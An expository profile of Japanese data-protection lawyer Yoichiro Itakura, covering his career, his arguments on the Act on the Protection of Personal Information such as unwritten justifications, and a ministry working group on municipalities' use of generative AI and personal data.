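# Yoichiro Itakura: a Japanese data-protection lawyer's career and move into AI law

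## Legal training, entry to the bar and the government privacy office, 2002 to 2016

Yoichiro Itakura (板倉陽一郎) is a Japanese attorney and a partner at Hikari Sogoh Law Offices in Tokyo, known for work on personal information law. Itakura's main subject is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which governs how businesses and public bodies in Japan handle personal data. Itakura spent nearly three years as an official in the government office then responsible for the Act, has held visiting posts at research institutes in AI, informatics and medicine since 2017, and has sat on several government expert groups, some of them on the use of AI. In 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which interprets and enforces the APPI, gathered outside views on how to reform it. The PPC's *Summary of Opinions on How to Proceed with the Three-Year Review* (2025) lists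 Itakura among eight individual experts who contributed.

Itakura graduated from Keio University's Faculty of Policy Management in 2002, took a master's degree in social informatics at Kyoto University in 2004, and finished Keio Law School in 2007. Itakura became an attorney in 2008 and joined Hikari Sogoh the same year. These dates come from two nearly identical biographical notes published by Itakura. One is at the front of *Unwritten Justifications in the Personal Information Protection Act* (2024), Itakura's slides for a study group on telecommunications law. The other is at the end of *The Second Three-Year Review of the APPI and the State of Data-Use Legislation* (2026), a write-up of a seminar talk by Itakura published by JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation active in data protection.

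Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the APPI in 2003, and it came fully into force in 2005, so a lawyer who qualified in 2008 had only about three years of practice under it to learn from.

### How the APPI works

A business that handles personal information must first specify what it will use the information for. Under Article 18 it may not go beyond that purpose without the person's prior consent, and under Article 21 it must publish the purpose or notify the person of it. Under Article 20 a business normally needs consent even to acquire sensitive personal information. This category covers facts that can lead to discrimination, and the PPC's *Basic Approach to the Cabinet Orders and Rules* (2026) gives religious belief, medical history and criminal record as examples. Article 27 normally requires prior consent for third-party provision, which means passing personal data to another person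 or organisation. A contractor that processes data on a business's behalf does not count as a third party, but the business must supervise the contractor.

These consent rules have largely overlapping exceptions. A business does not need consent where another law provides for the use or disclosure. If consent is hard to obtain, it may also go without it to protect someone's life, body or property, or where public health or the sound upbringing of children especially requires it. It may help a public body carry out its legal duties without consent if asking for it would interfere with those duties. Universities and other research institutions have their own exceptions, which the Diet set out in more detail in 2021. A further exception lets a business collect sensitive information that the person concerned, a public body, a news organisation or certain others have already made public.

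In the talk that JIPDEC published, Itakura described the PPC's reading of the condition that consent be hard to obtain as quite severe, since a web service can contact its users and therefore, on this reading, can ask for their consent. The lists also lacked two grounds available under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows a company to process data because a contract with the person requires it, or because the company has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's. Japanese industry groups asked for similar exceptions, as Itakura noted in 2024, and complained that they needed consent even to perform a contract or prevent fraud.

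An ordinary clinic visit involves most of these rules. The clinic records a patient's medical history, which is sensitive personal information, in order to treat them. If the doctor refers the patient to a hospital and sends the record there, that is third-party provision. The patient is conscious and present, so it is hard to argue that consent was difficult to obtain, and no other exception plainly fits. Clinics still send such records every day, relying on guidance that the PPC's secretariat and the health ministry issued in 2017, which Itakura quotes at length in the 2024 slides. The two authorities treat the patient as having given implied consent if sharing the record is necessary for the patient's care and the clinic has displayed this purpose on its premises. A patient can still insist on being asked first, and the clinic must then comply. Implied consent would not cover selling the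 record to a marketing company, so the clinic would have to ask the patient before doing that.

Public bodies follow a parallel set of rules. They may use or share personal information for a new purpose only if a law provides for it or one of several conditions applies. For example, the person may consent, or an agency may need the information for its legal duties and have reasonable grounds for using it. These rules sat in separate statutes and local ordinances until a 2021 amendment brought them into the APPI, from April 2022 for national bodies and from April 2023 for local governments, according to the PPC's *Basics of the APPI* (2022).

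### The Consumer Affairs Agency, 2010 to 2012

When Itakura entered government, Japan had no single privacy authority. Each ministry supervised the businesses in its own field, an arrangement Japanese lawyers call the competent-minister system. In an English description from about October 2011, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said that the state expected businesses to regulate themselves first, with enforcement by ministries as a last resort. The Consumer Affairs Agency was responsible for the Act as a whole, through a small unit called the Personal Information Protection Promotion Office.

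Itakura worked there from April 2010 to December 2012 as a policy planning officer, a fixed-term post ranked as assistant division director. The fullest account of the job is in *In-House Report* (2024), Itakura's article for a Tokyo bar association's magazine. Itakura was in the second year of practice when the agency advertised the post, applied independently, and told the head of the firm only after getting it. The head had always encouraged secondments to ministries, and Itakura writes, with a joking "probably", that the firm was happy with the move.

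The office had a director, another fixed-term attorney who handled domestic matters, Itakura, and a junior official from another ministry. An official on loan from a local government joined them later. The PPC, which does the same work and a good deal more, had an authorised staff of 221 according to its report for fiscal 2023. Itakura was the only person on the international side and the first attorney in the post, as the two previous holders had been researchers. He attended every international data-protection meeting Japan took part in: the annual conference of the world's privacy commissioners, the Asia-Pacific forum of privacy authorities, and working-level meetings of the OECD and of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic grouping. Colleagues from other ministries came to some of these meetings, but nobody else from Japan went to all of them. Itakura, who had never studied abroad, negotiated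 texts in English and had to answer any question about how Japan did things, sometimes from national privacy commissioners.

In September 2010 the office presented two sets of slides to an expert panel under the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body. Both carry only the office's name, so Itakura's part in writing them is unknown, but the first covers exactly Itakura's brief. In *Responding to International Initiatives on Personal Information Protection* (2010), the Consumer Affairs Agency described Japan as taking part in most international forums but being a full member of few. Japan belonged to the OECD and APEC. At the commissioners' conference, a gathering of some 600 people, it took part in the open sessions but attended the closed ones only as an observer. It had also just begun to observe the Asia-Pacific forum. The European Union restricted transfers of personal data to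 countries whose protection it had not found adequate. By then it had approved nine countries and territories, including Argentina and the Isle of Man, but not Japan.

Part of the difficulty was that Japan had no privacy commissioner, which the agency's slides define as a public body with legal guarantees of independence and powers of investigation. Fumio Shimpo, a Keio University scholar of information law, raised the matter with the same panel two months later. In *Multilateral Efforts on Personal Information Protection* (2010), he listed Japan's tasks as joining the commissioners' conference in full, passing the European test, and building a system for cooperation in cross-border enforcement.

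Japan made progress on the last of these while Itakura was in the post. APEC had a new arrangement under which a privacy authority in one economy could ask its counterpart in another for help, for example when a foreign contractor leaked the data of a Japanese company's customers. In September 2010 the Consumer Affairs Agency reported that ministries were still working out how to take part. They joined in December 2011. Enforcement in Japan was so scattered that it entered fifteen authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, the National Police Agency and the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, while Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, New Zealand and the United States had each entered one (APEC, 2011). Itakura mentions APEC meetings among his duties but does not describe this arrangement, and APEC named no Japanese official.

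At home, the office faced a problem that officials called overreaction. Schools, neighbourhood associations and local governments were withholding information that the Act allowed them to share. The second set of slides, the agency's *Publicity and Awareness Work on the APPI* (2010), describes pamphlets, posters, a video and a round of public briefings in thirteen prefectures over the winter before Itakura arrived. The briefings drew 3,293 applications, including 1,459 from local governments and 440 from schools. According to Itakura, a staff of five shared the office's everyday work, which included regional briefings like these, preparing answers for the Diet, briefing its members, and commenting on other ministries' bills, such as the bill for My Number, Japan's national identification number.

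Itakura learned from routine work in government what officials worry about and how they reach decisions. Itakura did not work on amending the APPI itself, and grants that doing so gives a lawyer a more direct advantage, because an official who drafts an amendment can return to practice as the specialist on it. To show how knowing the ministries helps, Itakura gives the example of a client whose plan is unlawful under current rules. In Itakura's view, a lawyer who only tells the client so is of no value at all. A lawyer who knows the ministries can suggest requesting a formal opinion in advance, applying to test the plan in a regulatory sandbox (a trial under relaxed rules), or taking the case to politicians, and will know whom to approach and when.

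### From the ministries to the PPC

Pressure for a single authority grew during Itakura's secondment. The expert panel's *Report of the Expert Panel on Personal Information Protection* (2011) devoted a section to the idea. In December 2013, a year after Itakura had returned to Hikari Sogoh, the government's IT strategy headquarters adopted a reform plan with an independent privacy commissioner as its first item. Itakura explained the plan at a conference on internet governance in March 2014. According to Itakura's *Main Directions of the Policy for Revising the System* (2014), one weakness of the existing law was that information either counted as personal or fell outside administrative regulation altogether. The government proposed an intermediate category of data, altered to make it less likely to identify anyone, that businesses could pass on without consent.

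The Diet amended the Act in 2015 and moved the work of Itakura's old office to the PPC, which opened in January 2016. The ministries continued to supervise private business until the amendment came fully into force in 2017, when the PPC took over. In December 2016, a PPC official still described the competent-minister system, with its 38 separate guidelines, as the current arrangement (JIPDEC, *Latest Developments towards Enforcement of the Amended APPI*, 2016).

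The PPC is a commission whose members decide jointly and independently of ministers. It writes the detailed rules and guidelines under the Act, receives reports of data leaks, inspects and advises businesses and public bodies, mediates complaints, deals with foreign authorities and reports to the Diet each year. Its guidelines matter a great deal in practice because its formal powers have seen little use. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative law, explained in BUSINESS LAWYERS' *Professor Katsuya Uga on the 2026 APPI Amendment* (2026) that the PPC could normally issue an order only after a business had ignored a formal recommendation without good reason, and only if serious harm to someone's rights was imminent. It could skip the recommendation in an emergency, but had done so only once in twenty years. Itakura complained in the 2026 talk that most of the PPC's interventions concern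 security and that it has hardly policed consent or the purposes for which businesses use data. If that is right, the Act's central rules have depended largely on businesses and their lawyers choosing to follow them.

The 2015 amendment also introduced the three-year review. The Act had gone ten years without a major revision, while technology allowed uses of personal data that its drafters had not foreseen. The current wording of the duty dates from a 2020 amendment and appears in the PPC's *How to Proceed with the Three-Year Review* (2025). Every three years the government must examine how the law is working, in light of international trends, advances in information technology and the growth of new industries that use personal information, and must act on the results if it sees a need. The deadline applies only to the examination, and new law can take much longer. The 2020 amendment took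 full effect in April 2022, the PPC opened the second review in November 2023, and the Diet passed the resulting amendment, which eases the use of personal data for AI development, in July 2026.

Every business now had to keep up with the amendments, and few attorneys knew the Act well enough to help, so Itakura kept doing personal information work almost without a break after leaving the agency. His clients in those first years were mostly IT companies and manufacturers that wanted to actively use personal data. He became a partner at Hikari Sogoh in April 2016, according to the biographical notes.

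## Research posts and writing on data law, 2017 to 2024

In April 2017, a year after becoming a partner, Itakura took up a visiting post at RIKEN, the first of five he held at research institutions. A visiting post gives an outsider a title and a part in the institution's research while they keep a main job elsewhere. Itakura went on practising at Hikari Sogoh throughout. Professors hold such posts too. According to Kyoto University's *Inatani, Tatsuhiko*, a law professor there has also been a visiting researcher at RIKEN since 2019.

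### The five posts

Itakura joined the group on AI in society at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, which develops machine-learning methods and their applications and is part of RIKEN, a large national research institute. The centre also had an Information Law Team, led by a Niigata University law professor who joined RIKEN the same year, according to the profile *Masatomo Suzuki*.

In May 2018 (June, according to slides from that October), Itakura became a visiting professor at the National Institute of Informatics, which does research on computing and information and runs shared services for universities. In May 2020 he also became a visiting professor at Osaka University's Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues, which studies how new technologies affect society. Another practising lawyer became a guest professor there the same month (law-firm profile *Hiroyuki Sanbe*).

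The last two posts are closer to specific uses of AI. Since April 2021 Itakura has been a visiting researcher at the National Cancer Center's research institute, in the division that develops medical AI. In September 2023 Itakura became a visiting senior researcher at Waseda University's institute for AI robots.

It is unclear whether Itakura still holds the RIKEN post. His entry in KAKEN, the national database of research grants, lists his affiliation as Osaka for 2026, while an older copy listed RIKEN for 2025. The entry shows only one current affiliation, so he may simply have registered a new grant through Osaka. JIPDEC's biographical note for the February 2026 talk still lists all five posts, without end dates, but the RIKEN post could have ended with Japan's fiscal year in March, a few weeks after the talk.

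Itakura is also a director of the Law and Computer Society and an auditor of the Japanese Association for Medical AI and the Data Society Alliance, which promotes data sharing.

### Grants and publications

Itakura has taken part in six publicly funded research projects, always as a member rather than the principal investigator. Four dealt with online platforms that abuse their bargaining power over consumers, personal data that crosses borders, the effect of data-protection law on research, and legal support for disaster victims. The other two are about dark tourism, or travel to places associated with death and disaster. The earlier of these ran from 2018 to 2020 and covered subjects such as Minamata disease and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Its recorded results include an article by Itakura on disasters and personal information and one on privacy-preserving data mining.

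KAKEN lists 46 publications and talks by Itakura from 2018 to 2025, including some duplicates, and none has AI in its title. Six are joint talks with Mayu Terada, a legal scholar at Hitotsubashi University, on privacy bills in Britain, the United States and Australia and on digital government in Europe. The list covers only grant-related work, so Itakura may have written about AI elsewhere, but it suggests that Itakura's research posts moved towards AI faster than the writing did. Itakura wrote mainly about the rules for collecting, combining and sharing data, which also apply to AI developers.

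A seven-part series on what Itakura calls privacy contracts began in May 2017, in the first issue of a journal on information law. Itakura summarised it in a question-and-answer paper in 2020. Businesses first used privacy policies to publish what the APPI required them to disclose. They then added consent to providing data to third parties, and later used their terms of service to collect that consent from everyone who signed up. A user's click therefore gives the business the consent it needs under the APPI and also commits the user, in private law, not to sue over the agreed use of the data. That commitment is the privacy contract. Itakura asks when it can fail even though the consent under the APPI is valid. For example, it may be void as unfair to consumers, or the business may have changed its terms in a way the Civil Code does not allow.

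Itakura had presented the series to a government study group in 2019, and the paper answers questions raised there. One member asked about a business that openly takes no security measures and has its users agree not to sue if their data leaks. Itakura replied that such a business would breach the APPI whatever its users had agreed, and that consumer law does not let it exclude all liability for gross negligence. Another member asked what he tells clients who want a privacy policy. He drafts one on request but compares such policies to sutras, which nobody reads closely. He advises clients to show users separately anything that would surprise them, and to find a plan that does not depend on consent if users would refuse the current one once they understood it.

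The 2019 article on privacy-preserving data mining covers a case where getting consent may be impractical. Itakura set out the problem in slides for a symposium in October 2018. Secure computation lets several organisations calculate a result from their combined data without seeing one another's records. Researchers in Estonia used it to link tax and education records and study whether students who worked fell behind. In Japan, the question was whether combining data this way counts as third-party provision, which would require consent from everyone whose data is used.

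A task force at a Japanese research institute on information law had accepted that the encrypted data was still personal, but asked the PPC to say that nobody was providing it to anyone. The PPC replied that encryption is a security measure and does not stop data from being personal information. Itakura pointed out that this did not answer the question, but concluded that the PPC had left businesses unable to assume they could go without consent. The Estonian authority, by contrast, had decided in 2014 that the study did not involve processing personal data at all. Its decision depended on four conditions: the purpose was research, the output was statistical, experts reviewed the software in advance and assessed its effect on privacy, and the organisations signed a contract not to collude.

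In August 2016, officials at Japan's economy ministry suggested that the law might drop the consent requirement for computation of this kind. By November, the ministry's working group promised only to study how such sharing should work, and Itakura calls the idea a phantom proposal. He supported wider use of the technology but warned that changing the law would achieve little unless the people whose data was used accepted it. No general rule let companies pool personal data for statistics without consent until the 2026 amendment.

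Itakura wrote more about cross-border data after 2020, and co-edited a book on it in 2023. His practical guide for Japanese universities, published in the National Institute of Informatics' magazine in September 2021, explained that the GDPR can apply to an institution with no office in Europe if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A Japanese university must follow the GDPR when it handles the data of students in Germany who attend an online information session held for them in German, but not when it holds a session in English for the whole world. The GDPR also applies if a university gives European volunteers an app and collects their location or health data, because this counts as monitoring.

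In Japan, health data raised the question of whether public bodies may anonymise data and share it on their own initiative. Itakura spoke about this at a conference in 2024 and developed the argument in a 2026 article. Under a scheme that began in 2017, national bodies invited businesses to propose uses for government-held data, and anonymised the data if they approved the proposal. They offered about 2,000 data files in fiscal 2020, but by March 2021 the scheme had produced only one case, in which a housing-finance agency supplied data on some 1.18 million people to an online bank. National university hospitals fall under the same scheme, although most of the APPI's private-sector rules apply to them. Itakura found the result perverse, since such a hospital could find it harder to share anonymised records than identifiable ones.

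The PPC's secretariat accepts that a public body may anonymise data without waiting for a proposal, if doing so falls within the purpose for which it holds the data. But it says that a public body may not create kinds of anonymised data that fall outside the special scheme, because no provision allows it. Itakura considers these positions inconsistent, because if the original purpose is enough in one case, it should be enough in the other. On this view, a hospital could include sharing among its purposes from the start, but would find it hard to add sharing after collecting the records.

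Three other works from these years deal with fields where AI is in use. A 2022 book covers personnel technology, a 2023 article is about what Japan could learn from the European Health Data Space (the EU's framework for sharing medical data), and a 2024 article covers the legal treatment of privacy-enhancing technologies.

### Unwritten justifications in the APPI

Many of these problems arise because the APPI requires consent for an activity that seems useful or even necessary, and none of the law's exceptions fits. In December 2024 Itakura proposed a general answer at a telecommunications law study group of the communications ministry's research institute. Itakura argued that an act that formally breaches the APPI can still be lawful because of a justification that the statute does not mention.

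Japanese private law already works this way. The Civil Code names only self-defence and necessity as justifications for harming someone. Courts also excuse acts that another law authorises and acts that are a proper part of someone's work ("legitimate business acts"), both of which the Criminal Code lists.

Itakura's starting point was a series of lawsuits that arose after large numbers of people filed disciplinary complaints against certain lawyers in 2017. The bar associations passed the complainants' names and addresses to those lawyers, who sued them for making improper complaints and gave the court a list of the complainants as evidence. Some complainants sued in turn, arguing that both the bar associations and the lawyers had invaded their privacy and provided personal data to third parties without consent.

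The Yokohama District Court and the Tokyo High Court rejected this in five judgments in 2021 and 2022, in almost identical words. They held that a breach of the APPI does not automatically entitle anyone to damages. They added that the disclosures were appropriate and not wrongful under civil law, and that it was therefore hard to say the disclosures breached the APPI either.

The last remark could mean that nobody breaches the APPI unless they are also liable in civil law. Itakura rejects this because civil liability requires damage and fault. Under that reading, a company that secretly sold its customers' data would not breach the APPI as long as no customer could prove a loss. But the purpose of the APPI is not compensation, and regulators do not normally have to prove intent or negligence unless a statute says so.

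Itakura therefore reads the judgments more narrowly. In his view, the disclosures were justified, and so were neither wrongful nor in breach of the APPI. The main evidence is that all five judgments describe at least one of the disclosures as "appropriate", a word that resembles the usual test for a legitimate business act. This is the better of the two readings, but the judgments give little support for a general doctrine. The courts had already said that a breach would not by itself lead to damages, so they had little need to decide whether there was one. The passages Itakura quotes do not mention justifications.

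Itakura also had to explain how a justification from private law could apply to a regulatory statute. Consent offers one link because it is a statement of a person's will, and Itakura's work on privacy contracts had already applied Civil Code rules to it. This link does not cover acts such as collecting sensitive information, which involve no such statement. Itakura preferred to argue that unwritten justifications apply directly in public law, and relied on a 1991 Supreme Court judgment. The mayor of Urayasu, a town near Tokyo, had ordered without legal authority that iron piles be removed from a harbour, and faced a claim to repay what the town had spent on the work. The court held that the mayor had dealt with an emergency in the only way possible and did not have to pay. According to a commentary that Itakura cited, the case did not meet the Civil Code's conditions for necessity, so Itakura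 concluded that the court had recognised a separate, unwritten justification.

That precedent is limited because the court excused only the spending and expressly said that the removal was not lawful under the harbour and enforcement statutes. The case also involved an emergency, whereas Itakura wants to justify things that hospitals and banks do every day.

Itakura also relies on guidelines for telecommunications companies that the PPC and the communications ministry issued jointly. A company may use, collect or share personal information covered by the secrecy of communications if the user consents or if there is "another justification", which, according to the official commentary, includes legitimate business acts, self-defence and necessity. Itakura infers that the PPC already accepts unwritten justifications, and that it cannot logically accept them for private communications while refusing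 them for ordinary personal data. The guidelines can also support the opposite conclusion. They forbid the use of such information without a justification, even when, as the commentary explains, the ordinary APPI rules would allow it. On that reading, the justification lifts only the separate duty of secrecy, and the company must still comply with the APPI.

### Uses and objections

Itakura considered how data-protection law affects doctors, lawyers, banks and couriers. Doctors now rely on implied consent to share a patient's record when they make a referral. Itakura would instead treat the sharing as part of their legitimate work, and he doubts that implied consent can survive once the law requires a parent's consent for a young child. Lawyers who file evidence containing personal data usually rely on the exception for protecting life, body or property, but the Personal Information Protection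 Commission (PPC) could insist that they first try to obtain consent. Banks that send money abroad must tell the customer how the destination country protects personal data, which Itakura calls impossible in practice. Couriers may not use the addresses on parcels to make their deliveries more efficient, because the PPC regards the addresses as data they handle for the sender.

Itakura would allow doctors and lawyers broad discretion. A district court held in 2011 that what a lawyer does on a client's instructions is normally justified, unless it is clearly illegal or the lawyer knew, or was grossly negligent in not knowing, that it would lead to an illegal result. For banks, couriers and other regulated businesses, Itakura suggests asking whether they have followed their industry's rules and stayed within their contract with the customer.

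Itakura argues for unwritten exceptions to the APPI, although the Act already contains long lists of exceptions and the Diet adds to them when it sees a need, as it did for research in 2021. He admits that the natural conclusion is to leave new exceptions to the Diet, but replies that a written list does not rule out unwritten exceptions, that some duties in the Act have no exceptions at all, and that legislation is slow even with a review every three years. The second point is persuasive for the duties that lack exceptions, such as the duty to publish certain details about the data a business holds. It is weaker for doctors and banks, because their problems arise under rules for which the Diet did write a list of exceptions and did not include them.

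Businesses also cannot easily know in advance what an unwritten justification would cover. Shinichi Wada, a private-law scholar whom Itakura quotes, sees little point in defining categories of justification when courts so often have to weigh the interests in each case. Itakura thinks rough categories are possible. He urges businesses to assert the justification openly and ask regulators for formal opinions, so that its conditions gradually become clear. But in the 2020 paper he had complained that rules were rarely clarified this way in Japan. The PPC gave guidance or advice 238 times in fiscal 2018 without publishing the content, and few privacy disputes other than large data leaks reached the courts. Until that changes, a business that relies on an unwritten justification risks having the PPC or a court disagree.

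In a comment for the same meeting, Terada agreed that courts and scholars are moving towards accepting unwritten justifications in administrative law, but noted the contrary view that an act without a basis in statute is unlawful. Terada thought the doctrine could cover only a limited range of cases, because the act must be urgent, appropriate and necessary, and that the APPI soon needs explicit provisions or at least guidelines. Most of Itakura's examples would fail the urgency requirement, since a routine referral or bank transfer is rarely urgent.

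Others wanted to rethink the Act itself. Hiromitsu Takagi, a researcher at a national institute for industrial technology, told the PPC in 2024 that the law over-regulated data use and generative AI, and repeated the criticism to a government panel in January 2025. Itakura thought that unwritten justifications would meet much of industry's demand for GDPR-style exceptions, and that Japan should develop its own doctrine and define typical cases instead of simply borrowing European law. The Diet's 2026 amendment includes an exception for contracts based on the GDPR's. Itakura told the JIPDEC seminar in February that year that the exception would cover foreign remittances.

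## Government study groups and the use of AI in public services

Itakura presented the theory of unwritten justifications to a study group, one of many through which Japanese ministries take outside advice. A ministry typically chooses the topic, invites around ten scholars, lawyers, officials or business people, and provides a secretariat that prepares the papers. The members meet for some months and then agree on a report. The group cannot make rules, and the ministry can ignore its advice, but ministries often base bills or guidelines on such groups' recommendations.

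Guidelines matter because Japan governs AI largely through soft law, meaning guidance without penalties of its own. The government's AI Guidelines for Business, first published in April 2024, cover everyone who develops, provides or uses AI, including ministries and town halls, but let each decide what measures to take. Public officials still have good reason to follow guidance, because residents can demand an audit of their municipality's spending, and an official who has followed a ministry's guidelines can more easily defend buying an AI service.

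### Itakura's roles

Itakura's slides from December 2024 list two government roles: member of the Justice Ministry's group on a database of civil judgments, and observer at the Consumer Commission's working group on consumer problems caused by digitalisation. The biographical note that JIPDEC published with the February 2026 talk lists membership of three other groups: the Internal Affairs Ministry's communications-law group, the same ministry's working group on AI in local government, and an expert committee for a Children and Families Agency study of generative AI in childcare. Neither source gives dates for these appointments.

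Members take part in the discussion and share responsibility for the report. Observers follow the meetings without that responsibility, often for an organisation that the outcome will affect. Itakura's role as an observer at the Consumer Commission is therefore weaker evidence that he helped make policy than his other four roles.

The local-government group has the fullest public record. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees local government and telecommunications, set it up under a larger study group on how municipalities can keep running as the population shrinks. The ministry's charter and member list name Osamu Sudo, a professor at Chuo University, as chair. Itakura was the only practising attorney among the ten members, who also included two legal scholars, two computing experts and officials from Kobe, Kagawa Prefecture, Beppu and the small town of Tawaramoto.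 The group met in private so that members could speak frankly, and the ministry published the papers and summary minutes afterwards. The minutes list Itakura as present at all six meetings but do not record who said what.

### What the group had to settle

Participants at the first meeting, on 23 January 2025, raised more legal problems than technical ones. According to the ministry's *Minutes of the First Meeting* (2025), one participant noted that no particular rules covered official documents written with generative AI. Another asked whether officials would need new legislation to enter personal information for a purpose other than the one for which the municipality held it. Several wanted to use such information more freely. One municipality imagined a system that would use records from different departments to suggest services to residents who asked for help.

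Another problem was that most municipalities would use a foreign company's model over the internet. The APPI treats this as handing data to a contractor, so the municipality must supervise the company. A participant said that public bodies already failed to do this, and suggested that the ministry instead explain how to choose a safe service.

On 5 March, the local governments of Kagawa and Kobe described how they used AI. Kagawa's three-person team had made a chatbot that about 800 employees used each month, partly to ask about accounting and other internal procedures. The team doubted that the chatbot could reliably write correct answers, and thought it might be more practical to show staff the closest existing questions and answers. Kobe had given its staff Microsoft's Copilot and passed binding ordinances on AI. One restricts the entry of confidential information into AI systems that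 the city has not confirmed to be safe. Another requires a risk assessment before the city uses AI in decisions that affect residents' rights. According to the meeting's minutes, one municipality had introduced an official AI tool partly because many employees already had AI apps on their own phones.

### The AI Promotion Act

The third meeting, on 18 April, covered the government's plans, including a bill to promote the development and use of AI. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025. In its slides, the ministry presented the bill as a way to encourage innovation while dealing with risks, and to make Japan the easiest country in which to use AI. The Act set up a headquarters led by the prime minister, with every other minister as a member, and requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. The government must also issue guidelines in line with international norms, investigate cases in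 which AI harms people's rights, and give businesses guidance and advice. Businesses must cooperate with the government's measures, and municipalities must draw up their own measures to suit their area.

The Act contains no penalties. The ministry's *Minutes of the Third Meeting* (2025) describe it as a framework law that leaves regulation to existing statutes, such as the Penal Code and industry-specific laws. One participant concluded that the government would have to keep amending those statutes, and hoped that reports from municipalities would prompt it to. The Act changed little for a town that wanted to put residents' records into a chatbot, because the APPI still set the binding rules.

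The evidence on the slides does not clearly support a law of this kind. Japan ranked twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States, and only 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI. These figures support promoting AI. But the slides also cited a KPMG survey in which 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought current rules made it safe to use. The government responded to this distrust mainly with guidance.

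Under a guideline that took effect in May 2025, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, uses checklists when it buys generative AI, and refers high-risk projects to an advisory board. The guideline does not bind municipalities, though the government expects them to consult it where useful.

### Confidential and personal data

The group spent most of its fourth meeting, on 16 May, on this subject, and heard from the PPC's secretariat. Municipalities grade their information by confidentiality. Class 1 is the least sensitive, class 2 covers material not meant for immediate publication, and classes 3B and 3C include residents' personal data. Under the ministry's security guidelines, a municipality may not enter anything in class 2 or above into a cloud service that anyone can use by accepting standard terms. It may use other cloud services if it takes precautions such as encryption and access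 controls, but for classes 3B and 3C the service must also be on a government register of services assessed for security.

These limits come from soft law. At the second meeting a participant had said that no statute forbids putting class 2 information into generative AI, but municipalities remained cautious. One told the third meeting that it kept its data in Japan, stopped the provider from training on it and stored its reference documents on its own premises. It still banned entering class 2 information because it could not tell whether this was allowed.

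A file can still count as personal data after a town blacks out the names, because the APPI judges whether data is personal from the position of the body that supplies it, and the town can match the file to the original. The PPC had taken a similar position on encryption when researchers asked about secure computation. Since almost everything a municipality holds relates to some resident, a ban on using personal information with AI would rule out most uses beyond drafting speeches and summarising meetings.

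One participant proposed that a municipality could enter personal information if the provider was a Japanese company with servers in Japan and did not train its model on the data, and if the text alone did not identify anyone. The fifth meeting, on 20 June, showed how hard these conditions were to apply. The ministry wanted to feature a trial in which welfare staff recorded their visits to residents and used AI to transcribe and summarise the conversations. The ministry's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting* (2025) show that the provider appeared to be foreign, that it processed the data in several countries, and that a conversation about someone's welfare could easily identify them. Some participants also feared that the government would seem to be steering municipalities towards one company. Others wanted to include ambitious projects and discuss their risks openly.

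The final report mentions the trial without endorsing it and says the municipality is still checking its safety. In another, less risky example, staff mask identifying details before the AI summarises a consultation.

The ministry's *Report of the Working Group on the Use of AI in Local Government* (2025) concluded that municipalities should not rule out generative AI merely because data is personal. They should first ask whether the use is limited to what the purpose requires, whether the text identifies someone by itself, whether the APPI requires consent, which country's law applies to the servers, and whether the provider will train on the data. The report also urged municipalities to tell residents what information they enter and how it improves services.

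The answers do not settle whether a municipality may go ahead. The ministry's *Minutes of the Sixth Meeting* (2025) record that at the last meeting, on 23 July, a participant asked the ministry to explain that using text that identifies someone is neither automatically banned nor actively recommended. Another said that the report could not permit such use unconditionally while the security guidelines remained unrevised, but welcomed its statement that there was no blanket ban. The report should reassure officials who thought the law forbade any use of personal data, but it leaves municipalities to judge whether a particular use is allowed, and several had asked for help because they could not make that judgement.

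The group also left open whether officials may enter information that people have little choice but to provide, such as the private details they must disclose to receive public assistance. A participant said this question was beyond the group's remit and offered to take it to a separate study group on AI and general administrative law.

### A template for municipalities

The group found it easier to decide what the ministry should publish. By 31 December 2024, 87.2% of prefectures and 90% of the twenty designated cities, which are large cities with some of a prefecture's powers, had introduced generative AI, but only 29.9% of ordinary municipalities had. On that date, 1,004 of Japan's 1,788 local governments, all of them ordinary municipalities, had no guidelines for its use and were not drafting any.

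That number somewhat overstates the gap, since only 97 of the 573 local governments that had fully introduced generative AI lacked guidelines. Most of the 1,004 had not yet adopted an official tool, but their employees could still be using AI on their own phones without having been told what information they must keep out of it.

Participants complained that municipalities were each spending time on nearly identical rules. Before the fifth meeting, members suggested that the ministry publish a template instead of a guideline, and make clear that municipalities could add to it. One participant agreed but wanted limits on local variation, because municipalities with fewer staff would increasingly have to share work. The final report recommended a template and more practical examples. It also suggested that small municipalities share an AI adviser or borrow one from their prefecture, since few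 could hire their own.

The ministry published the template in December 2025, in a revised guidebook on AI for local governments. The template adapted rules the Digital Agency had written for ministries. According to the ministry's slides from July 2026, employees must take training before they use generative AI and must learn which tasks and information their municipality allows. They may not enter anything learned at work into AI apps they have installed privately on their own devices. They must check the output as carefully as its purpose requires, correct anything discriminatory or otherwise harmful, and report serious problems. Each municipality must decide for itself which classes of information to allow.

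By 31 October 2025, the number of local governments without guidelines had fallen to 737, while 853 had adopted them and 198 were drafting them. The template did not cause this improvement, because the ministry published it more than a month later. Adoption of AI also rose quickly over those ten months, reaching every prefecture and designated city and 45.6% of other municipalities, and many local governments probably wrote their rules as they introduced the tools.

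The ministry's *Adoption of Generative AI in Local Government* (2026) also shows how cautious those rules were. Among local governments with guidelines, 654 allowed class 1 information and 293 allowed class 2, but only 59 allowed class 3C and 49 allowed class 3B. The most common type of contract was still the standard-terms service, which municipalities may not use for confidential information. These answers date from three months after the final report, so they are weak evidence of its eventual effect, but they show that few municipalities had yet taken up the use of personal data that the group had tried to make possible.

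### The successor group and Itakura's own views

In July 2026 the ministry opened a new study group on what it calls AI transformation in local government. Itakura is not on its member list and did not attend the first meeting, on 9 July. Sudo is again the chair, and the only other member from the earlier group is Satoshi Narihara, a legal scholar at Kyushu University. The new group includes a different practising attorney, and the PPC's secretariat attends as an observer.

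Its members are considering AI that acts with less supervision. According to the minutes, participants asked how a municipality could explain or reproduce an AI agent's decision, and how much of the agent's work staff should check when checking everything would cancel out the time saved. One participant suggested that AI systems might eventually audit one another. Another returned to the purpose limits and asked whether a municipality could define its purposes around events in a resident's life, so that one service could help with all the procedures that follow a birth or a move.

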